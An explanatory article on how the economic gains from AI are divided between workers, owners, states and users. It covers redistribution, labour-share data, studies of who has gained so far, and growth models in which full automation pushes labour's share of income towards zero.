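# Should the gains from AI be shared? Redistribution, abundance and the zero-sum view

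## What does it mean to share the gains from AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work which used to need human thought, such as writing programs, translating contracts or answering customers. When it does this work more cheaply than people, an economy can produce more from the same resources. The extra output is the gain from AI. Sharing the gains means influencing who gets that output, through market rules, company ownership, or taxes and public spending.

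The question arises because most people live on what they earn from work, while a much smaller group owns most company shares. If AI makes production cheaper and human work less valuable, income will tend to move from workers to the owners of machines, software and data centres. Economists often reason from the extreme case of full automation, in which machines can do every economically valuable task.

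AI in late 2026 is still some way short of that, but the question has become practical. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that work through a task in many steps, now finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading models on the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard for a human employee. Investors already value AI companies very highly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market, 19 November, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

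### Where one unit of output goes

In an invented example, a firm charges $100 to translate a contract. It pays $65 of that to translators and $15 in tax, which leaves $20 for its owners. Then the firm and its rivals buy an AI service that drafts each translation for a human to check, and competition pushes the price down to $70 per contract.

| Who receives it | Before AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
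| Workers (wages) | $65 | $20 | −$45 |
| The firm's owners (profit) | $20 | $25 | +$5 |
| The AI supplier (fee) | $0 | $15 | +$15 |
| The state (taxes) | $15 | $10 | −$5 |
| The customer (money saved) | $0 | $30 | +$30 |
| Total | $100 | $100 | $0 |

The changes add up to zero because the table covers only a single contract. Any gain to the country comes from what happens next. Translators who find other work worth $45 add that much to the economy's output. Customers who could never afford a translation at $100 may buy one at $70. If neither happens, AI has mostly moved $45 a contract from the translators (and a little from the state) to other people.

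The AI supplier's $15 divides again, among its engineers, its shareholders, the makers of its chips, the owners of its data centres and the tax authorities of wherever it operates. Some of it may be rent, which in economics means income above what is needed to bring an asset or service into use. If the supplier would have provided the service for $6, a sum that covers its costs and a normal return on the money invested, the other $9 is rent. (Rent in this sense has little to do with what tenants pay a landlord, though land was the classic example.)

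Competition can turn a supplier's excess profits into savings for its customers. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that Anthropic's newest model is faster and considerably cheaper than the version before it, at $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $40 per million it returns. Customers gain from a price cut like this whether it reflects lower costs, thinner margins or both.

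For the same reason, a company can create a great deal of value and keep little of it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, collected press reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier, and that the company expects to burn through $45 billion of cash this year. A company's market value is a guess about its future profits, and it can swing widely. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, gained nearly $1 trillion in value on 23 November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia's Best Day Since 2003* (2026). Its shares fell 8% on 4 December.

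Market value is also a stock of wealth, whereas wages and profits arrive every year. ABC News calculated that $1 trillion split among everyone on Earth comes to almost $122 each. At that rate, Anthropic's entire value at its first close would give each person a single payment of about $213. A lasting benefit has to come from yearly profit, rent or tax, and for now there are only forecasts of how large those will become.

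### Labour share, capital share and inequality

Economists divide national income into the labour share, which is the fraction paid for work, and the capital share, which is the fraction paid to owners of productive assets. If a country earns $100 and pays $60 of it for work, its labour share is 60%.

The labour share is harder to measure than its definition suggests. According to Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026), the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's agency for work, adds up employees' wages, their benefits in kind and their employers' social contributions, then adds an estimate of how much of self-employed people's income is pay for work. That estimate requires judgement. A self-employed plumber's income, for example, is partly a wage and partly a return on a van and tools, and the plumber's invoices don't list the two separately.

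The choice of total matters even more. In January Fortune (2026) reported that American workers' share of output was the smallest on record, and the usual official series, from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, now stands at 53%. It is tempting to conclude that owners take the other 47%. DiSalvo and York, in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America’s Income*, reject that reading. They write for the Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally argues for lower taxes on business, but their arithmetic is easy to follow. Of each dollar of US income in the second quarter of 2026:

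- 50.4 cents went to employees as wages and benefits
- nearly 17 cents went to owners as after-tax profits, interest and rents, including 3.6 cents of "imputed rent", an estimate of what homeowners would pay to rent their own homes
- 6.7 cents went to the owners of unincorporated businesses, as a mix of pay and profit
- nearly 17 cents covered depreciation, the cost of replacing worn-out buildings, equipment and software
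- 9.8 cents went to governments in corporate income tax and in taxes on production and imports

Net income, which excludes depreciation and taxes, is a better guide than gross income to what people can spend. DiSalvo and York put labour's share of net income at 68.3% and capital's at between 22.6% and 31.7%, depending on how one treats unincorporated businesses. AI may widen the gap between gross and net income, because data-centre owners must replace their chips every few years. Readers comparing labour shares in arguments about AI should therefore check which total each share refers to.

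Small changes in these shares involve a lot of money. In 2024 the ILO found that labour's share of world income had fallen by 1.6 percentage points in twenty years, a shortfall it valued at $2.4 trillion a year, as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *Workers see dramatic fall in share of global income*. One percentage point is therefore worth about $1.5 trillion a year. How far AI could lower labour's share depends largely on how easily machines can replace workers, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution.

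Neither share measures the customer's gain. When the price of a translation falls from $100 to $70, each dollar buys more, and a worker whose share of national income is shrinking may still be able to afford more.

The labour share also leaves out how income varies from person to person, which economists measure with the Gini coefficient. It runs from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1 (one person has all of it). If half the people in a country divided all the income equally and the other half received none, the Gini coefficient would be 0.5. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) surveys proposals for a world where AI can do nearly all human work. Trammell and Ho expect a big rise in the capital share to push inequality up sharply, because a minority owns most of the capital. If everyone held an equal stake, the Gini coefficient could be zero even with a capital share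 of 100%.

### Redistribution and predistribution

Governments can act on this division through redistribution or predistribution. Redistribution uses taxes and transfers to change who ends up with income or wealth. A transfer is a government payment that is not made in exchange for work or goods, such as a state pension financed from general taxation. Predistribution changes who owns assets or earns income before taxes and transfers. Equitable Growth's *What is predistribution?* classifies raising the minimum wage as predistribution and topping up low-paid workers' pay with a tax credit as redistribution.

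The political scientist Jacob Hacker, who coined the word predistribution, describes it in On Point's *Could 'predistribution' shrink America's wealth gap?* as making sure the rewards of growth are well distributed before the government taxes anyone. The economists Olivier Blanchard and Dani Rodrik divide policies more finely, by whether they act before, during or after production. In the Roosevelt Institute's summary, public education acts before production and market regulation during it, so both count as predistribution, while social transfers come afterwards and count as redistribution.

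The case for acting early on AI is mostly about power. Huang and Manning argue in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* that by the time large-scale redistribution becomes necessary, the people who control the AI economy may be powerful enough to avoid paying for it. They would rather give people skills, computing power and shares in advance, and cite the GI Bill of 1944, which gave returning US soldiers education, housing and business loans.

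The two approaches overlap, though. Huang and Manning themselves accept that a universal basic income (UBI), a regular and unconditional cash payment to everyone, could count as predistribution if it came early enough for people to invest it in themselves. If a government funds a grant of company shares with a wealth tax, the grant itself is redistribution, but the dividends in later years are ordinary pre-tax income. The labels are useful for asking when a policy acts and what it changes, but they aren't enough to judge whether the policy is good.

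### Zero-sum, positive-sum and negative-sum

Arguments about sharing often depend on whether one side's gain must be another side's loss. A situation is zero-sum if the parties' gains and losses add up to zero, positive-sum if they add up to a net gain, and negative-sum if they add up to a net loss.

| Situation | Party A | Party B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| Positive-sum, both gain | +10 | +5 | +15 |
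| Positive-sum, one loses | +30 | −10 | +20 |
| Negative-sum | +5 | −20 | −15 |

A poker game among friends is zero-sum, a voluntary trade is normally positive-sum, and a war is usually negative-sum, even when one country wins some territory. People tend to forget the row in which party B loses 10. "Positive-sum" describes only the total, so a change can be strongly positive-sum and still leave millions of people worse off. A Pareto improvement, which leaves at least one party better off and none worse off, is a much stricter test.

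A growing total can also be divided in a zero-sum way. Suppose AI raises a country's output from 100 to 300, and ignore taxes for now.

| Outcome | Workers | Owners | Total | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 | 40 | 100 | 60% |
| Workers keep their share | 180 | 120 | 300 | 60% |
| Workers gain, but their share falls | 90 | 210 | 300 | 30% |
| Workers lose | 30 | 270 | 300 | 10% |

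The total rises by 200 in every outcome with AI, and workers and owners have a joint interest in reaching 300. But with the total fixed at 300, raising the workers' income from 90 to 180 leaves the owners with 90 less. So a person who calls AI positive-sum and a person who calls the division of its output zero-sum may both be right, and in much of the public argument they are talking past each other. The table also shows that workers' income can rise while their share falls, since workers who go from 60 to 90 have 50% more income but half their former share of the total.

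All this assumes that how a country divides its output does not affect how much it produces. The LPE Project, a network of legal scholars, traces the habit of treating these as separate questions to a theorem in welfare economics. With "lump sum" transfers, meaning taxes that do not influence anyone's behaviour, a government can in principle reach any efficient outcome it prefers, so one set of officials can manage total output while another decides how to distribute it. But real taxes do influence behaviour. If a heavy tax on owners discourages investment, dividing output better may reduce it from 300 to 280. The size of that loss is one of the main disagreements between supporters and opponents of sharing.

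### Two claims that go by the same name

"AI is zero-sum" can be a claim about income, that owners' profits rise because workers' wages fall. It can also be a claim about position, that rival states or companies, such as the United States and China or OpenAI and Google, are competing for a lead that only one of them can hold. Market share is the simplest example of this second claim. Shares always add up to 100%, so if Google's latest model is taking market share, as Forlini reports, some other company must be losing it, even if every company's sales are growing.

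Either claim could be true without the other. The United States and China might both grow richer from AI while workers in both countries become worse off. Alternatively, workers and owners in the leading country might prosper together while a country that fell behind lost influence or security. The remedies also differ. A tax can move income from shareholders to workers but will not end a race between governments, and an arms-control treaty would not change the split between wages and profits.

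People often combine the two claims by arguing that a country should not tax its AI companies because a rival would overtake it. This makes rivalry between states a reason not to reduce the owners' share. The argument might be correct, but it needs evidence that the tax would slow the companies down and that the country would lose more by falling behind than it would gain from the tax.

### Three aims of sharing

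People who agree that a government should share the gains from AI can have different aims. They may want to prevent poverty, compensate people who lose from AI, or give everyone part of the surplus. These aims would lead a government to pay different people different amounts.

Imagine that AI cuts a lorry driver's pay from $60,000 to $35,000, in a country where $20,000 is enough to stay out of poverty. A programme that only prevents poverty would pay the driver nothing. Full compensation would pay $25,000. A dividend from the surplus would pay the driver whatever it paid everyone else. Someone who was poor and out of work long before AI arrived would have a claim on the anti-poverty programme and the dividend, but not on compensation, because they lost no income to AI. A lawyer whose income drops from $400,000 to $250,000 because of AI would have the largest claim to compensation of the three,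 at $150,000, which many people would find hard to accept.

The amount to be transferred depends on the goal. The cost of preventing poverty depends on how many people are poor and what they need, so it need not rise as AI companies get richer. The cost of compensation depends on workers' losses, and calculating those requires estimating what each worker would have earned without AI, which gets harder every year. A dividend from the surplus grows with the surplus. In the example where output triples and workers' income falls from 60 to 30, a transfer of 30 would fully compensate workers as a group. If it reached each loser in the right amount, it would make the arrival of AI a Pareto improvement. Giving workers half of the 200 in new output, on top of what they had before, would take a transfer of 130.

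Some proposals serve more than one aim. Huang and Manning imagine a trucking company that gives some of its shares to a public fund in return for permission to run driverless trucks. The fund could pay a dividend to the public or help the displaced drivers, who might receive both transition support and shares in the companies replacing them. Huang and Manning also point to Norway, which taxes oil at 78% and puts the money into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund whose returns can pay for services or dividends. Norwegians benefit from that fund whether or not the oil industry has harmed them.

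How much these aims differ in practice depends on what AI does to work. Trammell and Ho distinguish a future in which many people lose their jobs and can't earn a decent living from a milder one in which plenty of well-paid jobs remain but capital's share of income rises. If most people lose their livelihoods, preventing poverty already means supporting a large part of the population, and compensation goes to many of the same people. In the milder future, few people are destitute and the losses may be modest, so the case for sharing depends mainly on dividing the surplus, where people disagree most about what anyone is owed.

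## Who has gained from AI so far?

AI has so far made some American industries more productive without putting large numbers of people out of work. Workers in those industries have gained, mostly because employers hired more of them, but owners appear to have gained more. Worldwide, most of the measurable benefit is in rich countries and in professional work.

### Workers and owners in exposed industries

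*AI, Output, and Employment* (Johnston and Makridis, 2026) is the most direct attempt to measure how the gain was split between workers and owners. Johnston and Makridis started with scores for how much AI could do, or help with, the tasks in each occupation. They combined these scores with each industry's pre-pandemic mix of occupations in each state to calculate how exposed the industry was to AI there. They tracked output, jobs and wages from 2017 to 2024, using records that cover more than 95% of US employers.

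To isolate the effect of AI, Makridis and Johnston controlled for anything that affected a whole state or a whole industry in a given year. That leaves comparisons like the one they describe in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, between the oil industries in Texas and Oklahoma. The two employ different mixes of programmers and bid writers, so AI can help one more than the other.

A study found that one standard deviation of extra exposure to AI (roughly the distance from an average industry to the edge of the top sixth) raised output by about 10%, employment by 3.9% and the total wage bill by 4.8% by 2024.

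Suppose an industry produces $100 of output and pays $60 of it in wages, which is about the usual proportion. Its output rises to $110 and its wages to $62.88. Workers receive $2.88 of the extra $10, or 29%, and their share of the industry's output falls from 60% to just over 57%. (Makridis and Johnston put the fall at five percentage points, but that is the gap between the two growth rates.)

The paper describes the other 71% as profit, though taxes and depreciation also come out of it. The workers' 29% share depends on the estimate of output. The paper's abstract gives a 7% rise instead of 10%, which would put the workers' share at 41% with the same wage growth. The two output figures may cover different years, so 41% is only a rough check. Both shares are well below the 60% that workers would have received under the old division.

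Most of labour's gain came from extra jobs. Employment rose by 3.9% and total pay by 4.8%, so average pay rose by less than 1%. That fits the 1.0–1.1% rise in hourly wages that Makridis and Johnston found in separate census data, where graduates gained 1.4% and other workers 0.46%. People who already had jobs in exposed industries therefore typically gained about 1% in pay.

These effects may be smaller than estimated. They begin in 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, and 10% is a lot to credit to the AI tools of that period. Makridis and Johnston point to early business products such as GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers. But Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* lists other factors that a measure of AI exposure might capture, including suitability for remote work and over-hiring during the pandemic. Makridis and Johnston's controls remove the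 effects of such factors where they hit an industry nationwide, but not those of a boom limited to, say, software firms in Texas.

Other studies have also found no mass job losses. In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, economists writing for the Bank for International Settlements examined more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. To separate the effect of AI from the tendency of better firms to adopt it sooner, they predicted each European firm's adoption from that of similar American firms. AI raised labour productivity by 4% and did not reduce employment.

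Young people are the main exception. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no economy-wide displacement, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Makridis and Johnston, however, found slightly larger wage gains for people aged 22 to 30 than for older workers. Both findings could be right, because wage data cover only people who have a job, and Makridis and Johnston's data stop in 2024.

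### Time saved around the world

In *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (2026), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, Fan and Nguyen started instead from what people ask AI to do. They used samples of about one million conversations with Claude, which Anthropic sorts by occupational task and publishes. For each task, they took an estimate of the hours AI saves, scaled it up to all AI services and valued the time at local wages.

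In their worked example, modifying existing software takes 3.54 hours without AI and 0.30 hours with it, a saving of 3.24 hours. This task accounts for about 4.3% of an assumed 800 million conversations a week, or 34 million. At a US programmer's wage of $50.89 an hour, the time saved is worth $5.6 billion a week, or $293 billion a year.

Across all tasks in 86 countries, the total was $2.7 trillion a year in February 2026, equal to 3.4% of those countries' GDP. This figure is uncertain because Claude itself estimated the hours saved, and the 800 million depends on third-party guesses about Claude's number of users and market share. Under other plausible assumptions, the total ranges from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion. It also leaves out the cost of providing AI and most use of AI inside company software.

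The distribution is more reliable than the total, because it does not depend on the scaling. In the United States it looked like this:

| Occupation group | Share of workers | Share of time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 23.2% | 83.6% |
| Managers | 11.7% | 5.7% |
| Clerical workers | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| Service and sales workers | 14.6% | 4.1% |
| All others | 42.2% | 1.2% |

The table slightly exaggerates the inequality, because the classification counts technicians' tasks, such as IT support, as professional ones. The gains are spread more evenly in the United States than in many other countries. Fan and Nguyen score each country from −1 (all gains in the lowest-paid work) to +1 (all in the highest-paid). The US scores 0.49, India 0.84 and Tanzania 0.98. In India, nearly all the time saved is in occupations that employ fewer than one worker in ten.

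The pattern is weakening as people use AI for more kinds of work. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the index fell in 53 of 110 countries, compared with 32 of 108 in the previous three months. The use of AI for teaching, sales and office tasks grew relative to its use for software.

The gap between countries is even wider. High-income countries account for 96% of the total, and the time saved is worth 4.2% of their GDP, compared with about 0.6% in middle-income countries and 0.1% in low-income ones. The figures exclude China, the largest AI market outside the West, because Anthropic does not operate there.

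Saving time with AI doesn't necessarily raise a worker's income. If a programmer uses AI to finish a three-hour job in twenty minutes, the programmer might go home early, the employer might take on more work with the same staff, or the client might pay less. Fan and Nguyen leave open how workers and firms divide the benefit.

### The falling labour share

The US labour share has dropped below the record low that Fortune reported in January. The latest official figure, for businesses outside farming, is 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). That is the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Nordqvist, 2026, *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*).

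The share has probably fallen again since. In the third quarter, productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% while labour costs per unit of output fell at a rate of 0.7%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The labour share is labour cost per unit divided by the price of a unit, so it drops whenever unit labour costs fall and prices do not. A separate measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, did fall, to 49.6%. Workers now look likely to receive under half of US income over 2026 as a whole, which would be the first time in records going back to 1929, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). This measure is lower than the labour share partly because it leaves out what self-employed people earn from their own work.

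Most of the fall in labor's share of US national income happened too early for AI to have caused it. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, dates the start of the fall to 2001, in a speech covered in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Until then the share had stayed between roughly 60% and 65% since the Second World War. It peaked at 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, according to figures in Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. Between 2010 and the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022, the share was therefore typically already 9 to 12 points below its peak, compared with 13.4 points today.

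That leaves a few points at most for AI to explain, and even those may have other causes. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, argues that the recent productivity gains predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*). The Johnston and Makridis results, however, suggest that AI lowers the labour share in the industries most exposed to it. AI may therefore be adding to a decline that began for other reasons, but nobody can tell how much from the national figure.

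### Who owns the gaining assets

The effect of a falling labour share depends on who owns the assets, and in the United States ownership is very unequal. The bottom half of US households hold less than 3% of wealth, the top tenth hold 59% and the top thousandth hold 15%, according to *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (Barr, 2026). If AI added $1 trillion to Americans' wealth and the gain were split in the same proportions among about 130 million households, those in the bottom half would get less than $500 each on average, while those in the top thousandth would get more than $1 million each.

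AI wealth is divided even less equally than wealth overall, because most of it so far consists of company shares, while much of what middle-income families own is their homes. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey of household finances, about 42% of families owned no shares at all, even through a fund or a retirement account. The other 58% includes many workers who own shares through small retirement accounts but depend far more on their wages.

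Some of the largest gains also built up in companies whose shares ordinary savers could not buy. Anthropic was private until 19 November, so the rise in its value up to that day went to its founders, staff and private backers, and indirectly to shareholders in Amazon and Google, which had both invested in it. Since the listing, anyone with a brokerage account has been able to buy shares, but at a price that already valued the company at well over $1 trillion. A pension saver who buys now will gain only if Anthropic does better than investors already expect.

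### What users gain for free

Users gain value that wages and profits don't measure. Someone who would pay $50 a month for a chatbot but gets it free is $50 a month better off, and the national accounts don't include that gain. Economists call it consumer surplus, and one way to estimate it is to offer people money to go without the product.

The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that generative AI had been worth about $97 billion to Americans in 2024, or roughly 0.3% of GDP. Some 82 million adults used it, and on average they wanted $98 to give it up for a month. The tools and their number of users have grown a great deal since then, so the present figure is probably higher. The amount can also differ greatly between a programmer who relies on AI all day and someone who asks it for recipes.

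This gain probably spreads more widely than share ownership does, since a free chatbot costs a poor user no more than a rich one. It also complicates the IMF figures. Anthropic's data record the task in each conversation but not the user's job. When a tenant uses Claude to draft a legal letter, the method attributes the hours saved to professional work, even though the tenant gains and a lawyer may have lost a fee.

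### Evidence about a tool

All these numbers come from a period when AI mostly helped people work. The employer records end in 2024 and the conversation data in February 2026. The conversation data covers only people using a chat window, so it leaves out business traffic from companies that build AI into their own systems, where a human is less likely to be involved. Fan and Nguyen roughly estimate that Anthropic's share of that traffic alone might be worth another $1.14 trillion a year.

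Johnston and Makridis separated tasks in which AI needs a human collaborator from tasks it can perform alone. Employment rose by about 4% and wages also rose where AI needed a collaborator, but where it could work alone, employment did not change significantly and total wages fell slightly. The 29% that workers received combines both groups, so it could shrink as AI becomes able to do more tasks alone, even if nothing else about the economy changes.

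These results also depend on workers being able to find other jobs. The job gains were concentrated in states where people change employers often, and were close to zero in states with low turnover. A translator who loses work to AI can still become a project manager or move to a firm that is hiring because AI has made it more productive, but under full automation AI could do those jobs too.

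## Could AI drive labour's share of income towards zero?

Labour's share of income could fall close to zero if machines become able to do almost everything people do and their owners keep adding more of them. In December 2025 Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argued that full automation would lead there, and that almost everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when it arrived, or to their heirs. (Trammell is an economist, and Patel hosts a podcast.)

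Labour's share of income can fall without wages falling. In a survey of growth theory, Trammell and Korinek conclude that full automation would lower labour's share in almost any model, but that wages might rise or fall.

### How easily machines replace workers

The elasticity of substitution measures how much firms change their mix of machines and workers when one becomes cheaper relative to the other. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) gives the example of wages rising by 10% relative to the cost of equipment. If firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is about 2. Machines and workers are called gross substitutes when the elasticity is above 1 and gross complements when it is below 1.

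Economists often write this as a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, a is the weight on capital and σ is the elasticity. If a unit of capital or labour earns what it adds to output, then:

Capital share = aK^ρ / [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]

Extra capital raises capital's share when σ is above 1, because ρ is then positive, and lowers it when σ is below 1, because ρ is then negative. When σ is exactly 1, the share stays at a however much capital there is.

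Suppose labour stays at 1, the weight on capital is 0.4, and capital grows from 1 to 100.

| Elasticity | Output | Capital share | Owners' income | Workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any (before the growth) | 1.00 | 40% | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 1.66 | 0.7% | 0.01 | 1.64 |
| 1 | 6.31 | 40% | 2.52 | 3.79 |
| 2 | 21.16 | 87% | 18.40 | 2.76 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 40.60 | 98.5% | 40.00 | 0.60 |

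With an elasticity of 0.5, owners have a hundred times as much capital, but their total income from it falls by 97%. With an elasticity of 2, workers' share drops from 60% to 13%, yet their income more than quadruples. With perfect substitutes, their share falls almost to zero and their pay doesn't change. Workers do best in the middle of the table, where machines make the country much richer but still require human labour.

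We can therefore infer little about pay from a vanishing labour share. More realistic models can also show wages rising while labour's share falls, though on a smaller scale. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), a 10% larger stock of AI capital raises output by about 1.4% and wages by about 0.35%, while labour's share falls by about 1% of its starting value.

### When pay would fall

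Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, gives a reason to expect that workers as a group won't lose. If AI made people's work less valuable, some of them could set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so an efficient, competitive economy must pay them at least that much. Restrepo expects wages to settle at the cost of the computing power needed to replicate each person's skills. Labour's share still tends to zero, because computing power keeps growing relative to a fixed number of people.

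This argument assumes that skill and computing power are the only scarce resources. Workers in the AI-free zone would also need land, energy and equipment, whose owners might earn more by using them for AI. Restrepo accepts that the argument fails if other resources are scarce, though he expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy.

Land matters more when it earns a larger share of income. If workers and robots are perfect substitutes, as in the table, but both need land and landowners receive half of all income, multiplying capital by 100 would cut pay by 84%, because robots would crowd the land that workers use. Trammell and Patel put natural resources' share of income at no more than about 5% today. If landowners received 5%, the same growth in capital would cut pay by 17%.

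Pay can also fall when owners move capital away from workers. Trammell imagines an economy in which either machines alone or workers with equipment can produce goods, and owners put their capital wherever it earns more. If 60% of the income from workers' production goes to labour and 40% to capital, doubling the productivity of machines working alone leads owners to withdraw about 69% of the workers' equipment, and pay falls by 37%. If technology also made each worker twice as productive, pay would instead rise by 26%. Pay therefore depends on whether improvements in workers' tools keep up with improvements in machines that work without them.

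*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) similarly concludes that labour income may not approach zero even as the share of tasks left to people does, provided that technology makes the remaining workers productive enough or capital builds up fast enough.

Averages can also hide large losses. In Restrepo's model, people with a scarce skill earn a premium until AI can do the last task that needs it. Their pay then drops to the cost of the computing power that replaces them. The drop is sudden if computing power is plentiful, because firms automate each task as soon as an algorithm can do it. If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually, and workers have time to move to other tasks.

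### Why Piketty's spiral could start

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from generation to generation unless governments redistribute heavily or a shock such as a large war intervenes. He reasoned that the rich save more of their income than the poor and earn higher returns on their savings.

Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. They argue that as the rich accumulated capital, labour became scarcer relative to it, and extra tools are of little use without more workers to use them. Returns on capital therefore fell and wages rose, so the growth in inequality corrected itself. Trammell and Patel compare capital owners to people who own the only wells in a desert. Each owner gains by digging another well, but if they all keep digging, the price of water collapses and they earn less than when they started.

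The evidence mostly supports Trammell and Patel. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Inventors have also mainly tried to save labour, which suggests that labour was the bottleneck. And if capital could already have sustained growth by itself, each improvement in technology should have made growth permanently faster, but the richest countries have grown at a roughly steady rate. Piketty's main evidence against this view is that capital's share of income dipped in Britain and France in the mid-twentieth century, when capital was scarce. Trammell and Patel reply that both countries regulated capital unusually heavily at the time, and that the pattern may reverse if housing is excluded.

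Capital tends to lose value as it accumulates if there are too few workers to use it. Full automation would remove this limit, because robots could run factories and build more robots without human workers. Capital could then keep its value as it multiplied, and the distribution of income would come to resemble the distribution of wealth, which is more unequal. Trammell and Patel give a Gini coefficient of 0.42 for US income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, and say it is probably well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Houses make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and an ordinary house would gain little value from automation.

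If everyone then saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and avoided shocks, income inequality would settle at a high level, which Trammell and Patel illustrate with a Gini coefficient of 0.95. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Differences in saving would push it higher still. Suppose two families each have $1 million, live entirely off their investments and earn 10% a year. One reinvests 80% of its income and the other 50%. After 50 years the first family has about $47 million and the second about $11 million. If the first family also earns 12% a year instead of 10%, it ends up with about $98 million.

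Richer investors often earn higher returns, partly because they can buy into private companies during their fastest growth. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%, according to Trammell and Patel, who expect the trend to continue. They concede that AI could help small savers pool their money or judge companies better. Anthropic's listing in November also shows that a very large AI company may still seek money from public investors.

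If nearly all income came from capital, inheritance would matter more because people could no longer catch up through wages. Today someone born with nothing can earn, save and overtake an heir who spends too much. In that world, a family that spent its fortune could probably never rebuild it, while rich families could use trusts to stop their descendants from spending theirs. Trammell and Patel expect poor countries to lose their chance to catch up for much the same reason, and they see a global, progressive tax on capital as essentially the only remedy.

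The argument that full automation would weaken what has limited inequality in the past is strong. How far inequality would then grow is much harder to predict, because it depends on whether habits of saving and giving would last for generations in a very different society.

### Who earns more: chips or software?

Data centres and the AI models that run in them are both "capital", but their owners may fare very differently. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) divides production into hardware and instructions. Hardware is everything that acts physically, including machinery, robots and computer chips. Instructions tell the hardware what to do, and they come from human minds or AI software. Hardware and instructions are gross complements, since a robot and its program are useless without each other.

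Growiec and colleagues then compare three futures in which governments do not intervene:

| Scenario | Human work's share in the long run | Hardware's share | AI software's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI remains a tool that needs people | Stable, well above zero | Stable | Towards zero |
| AI fully automates some essential tasks but not others | Stable, well above zero | Stable | Towards zero |
| AI can do all essential tasks | Towards zero | Towards 100% | Towards zero |

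Partial automation eventually has the same effect on labour's share of income as AI that remains a tool, though it raises output much more. People move into the tasks that AI cannot do, and those tasks take up a growing share of spending as everything else gets cheaper, which economists call the Baumol effect. Inequality may rise for a long time first, but it eventually declines towards its earlier level. On this view, labour would keep a substantial share of income even if AI automated 95% of essential work, and would lose it only if AI automated the remaining 5% too.

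Software loses its share of income in every scenario because it is so easy to copy. Once a company has trained a model, it can run as many copies as it has chips for. Software soon becomes plentiful relative to the other inputs it needs, and the income goes to those scarcer inputs. If capital in the CES table is read as software and labour as hardware, with an elasticity of 0.5, a hundredfold increase in software cuts its share from 40% to 0.7%.

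AI companies could still make a lot of money in the meantime. Growiec and colleagues expect software's share of income to soar for a while if plenty of hardware is ready for AI to use. They also assume that each input's earnings roughly follow what it contributes. A company with a lasting monopoly on the best model could charge more than that, so competition between AI developers affects how soon income moves to hardware.

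If robots can quickly build chips and more robots, the bottleneck could move from hardware to the energy, minerals and land that they use. Trammell and Patel think all income would presumably go to the owners of natural resources if solar panels and robot factories ever filled the world, though they expect that to be a long way off.

### Would owners keep adding capital?

Albrecht finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share of income to 60% or 70%, but he doubts it will reach 100%. He thinks that would require either perfect substitution between capital and labour, which would make labour worthless, or capital that grows without limit.

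The CES example shows a problem with his account of perfect substitution. Even when capital and labour are perfect substitutes, workers in the example receive 60% of income when capital is 1, and they earn the same amount when it reaches 100. Their share collapses only because capital grows so much, so the argument depends on whether owners would keep accumulating it.

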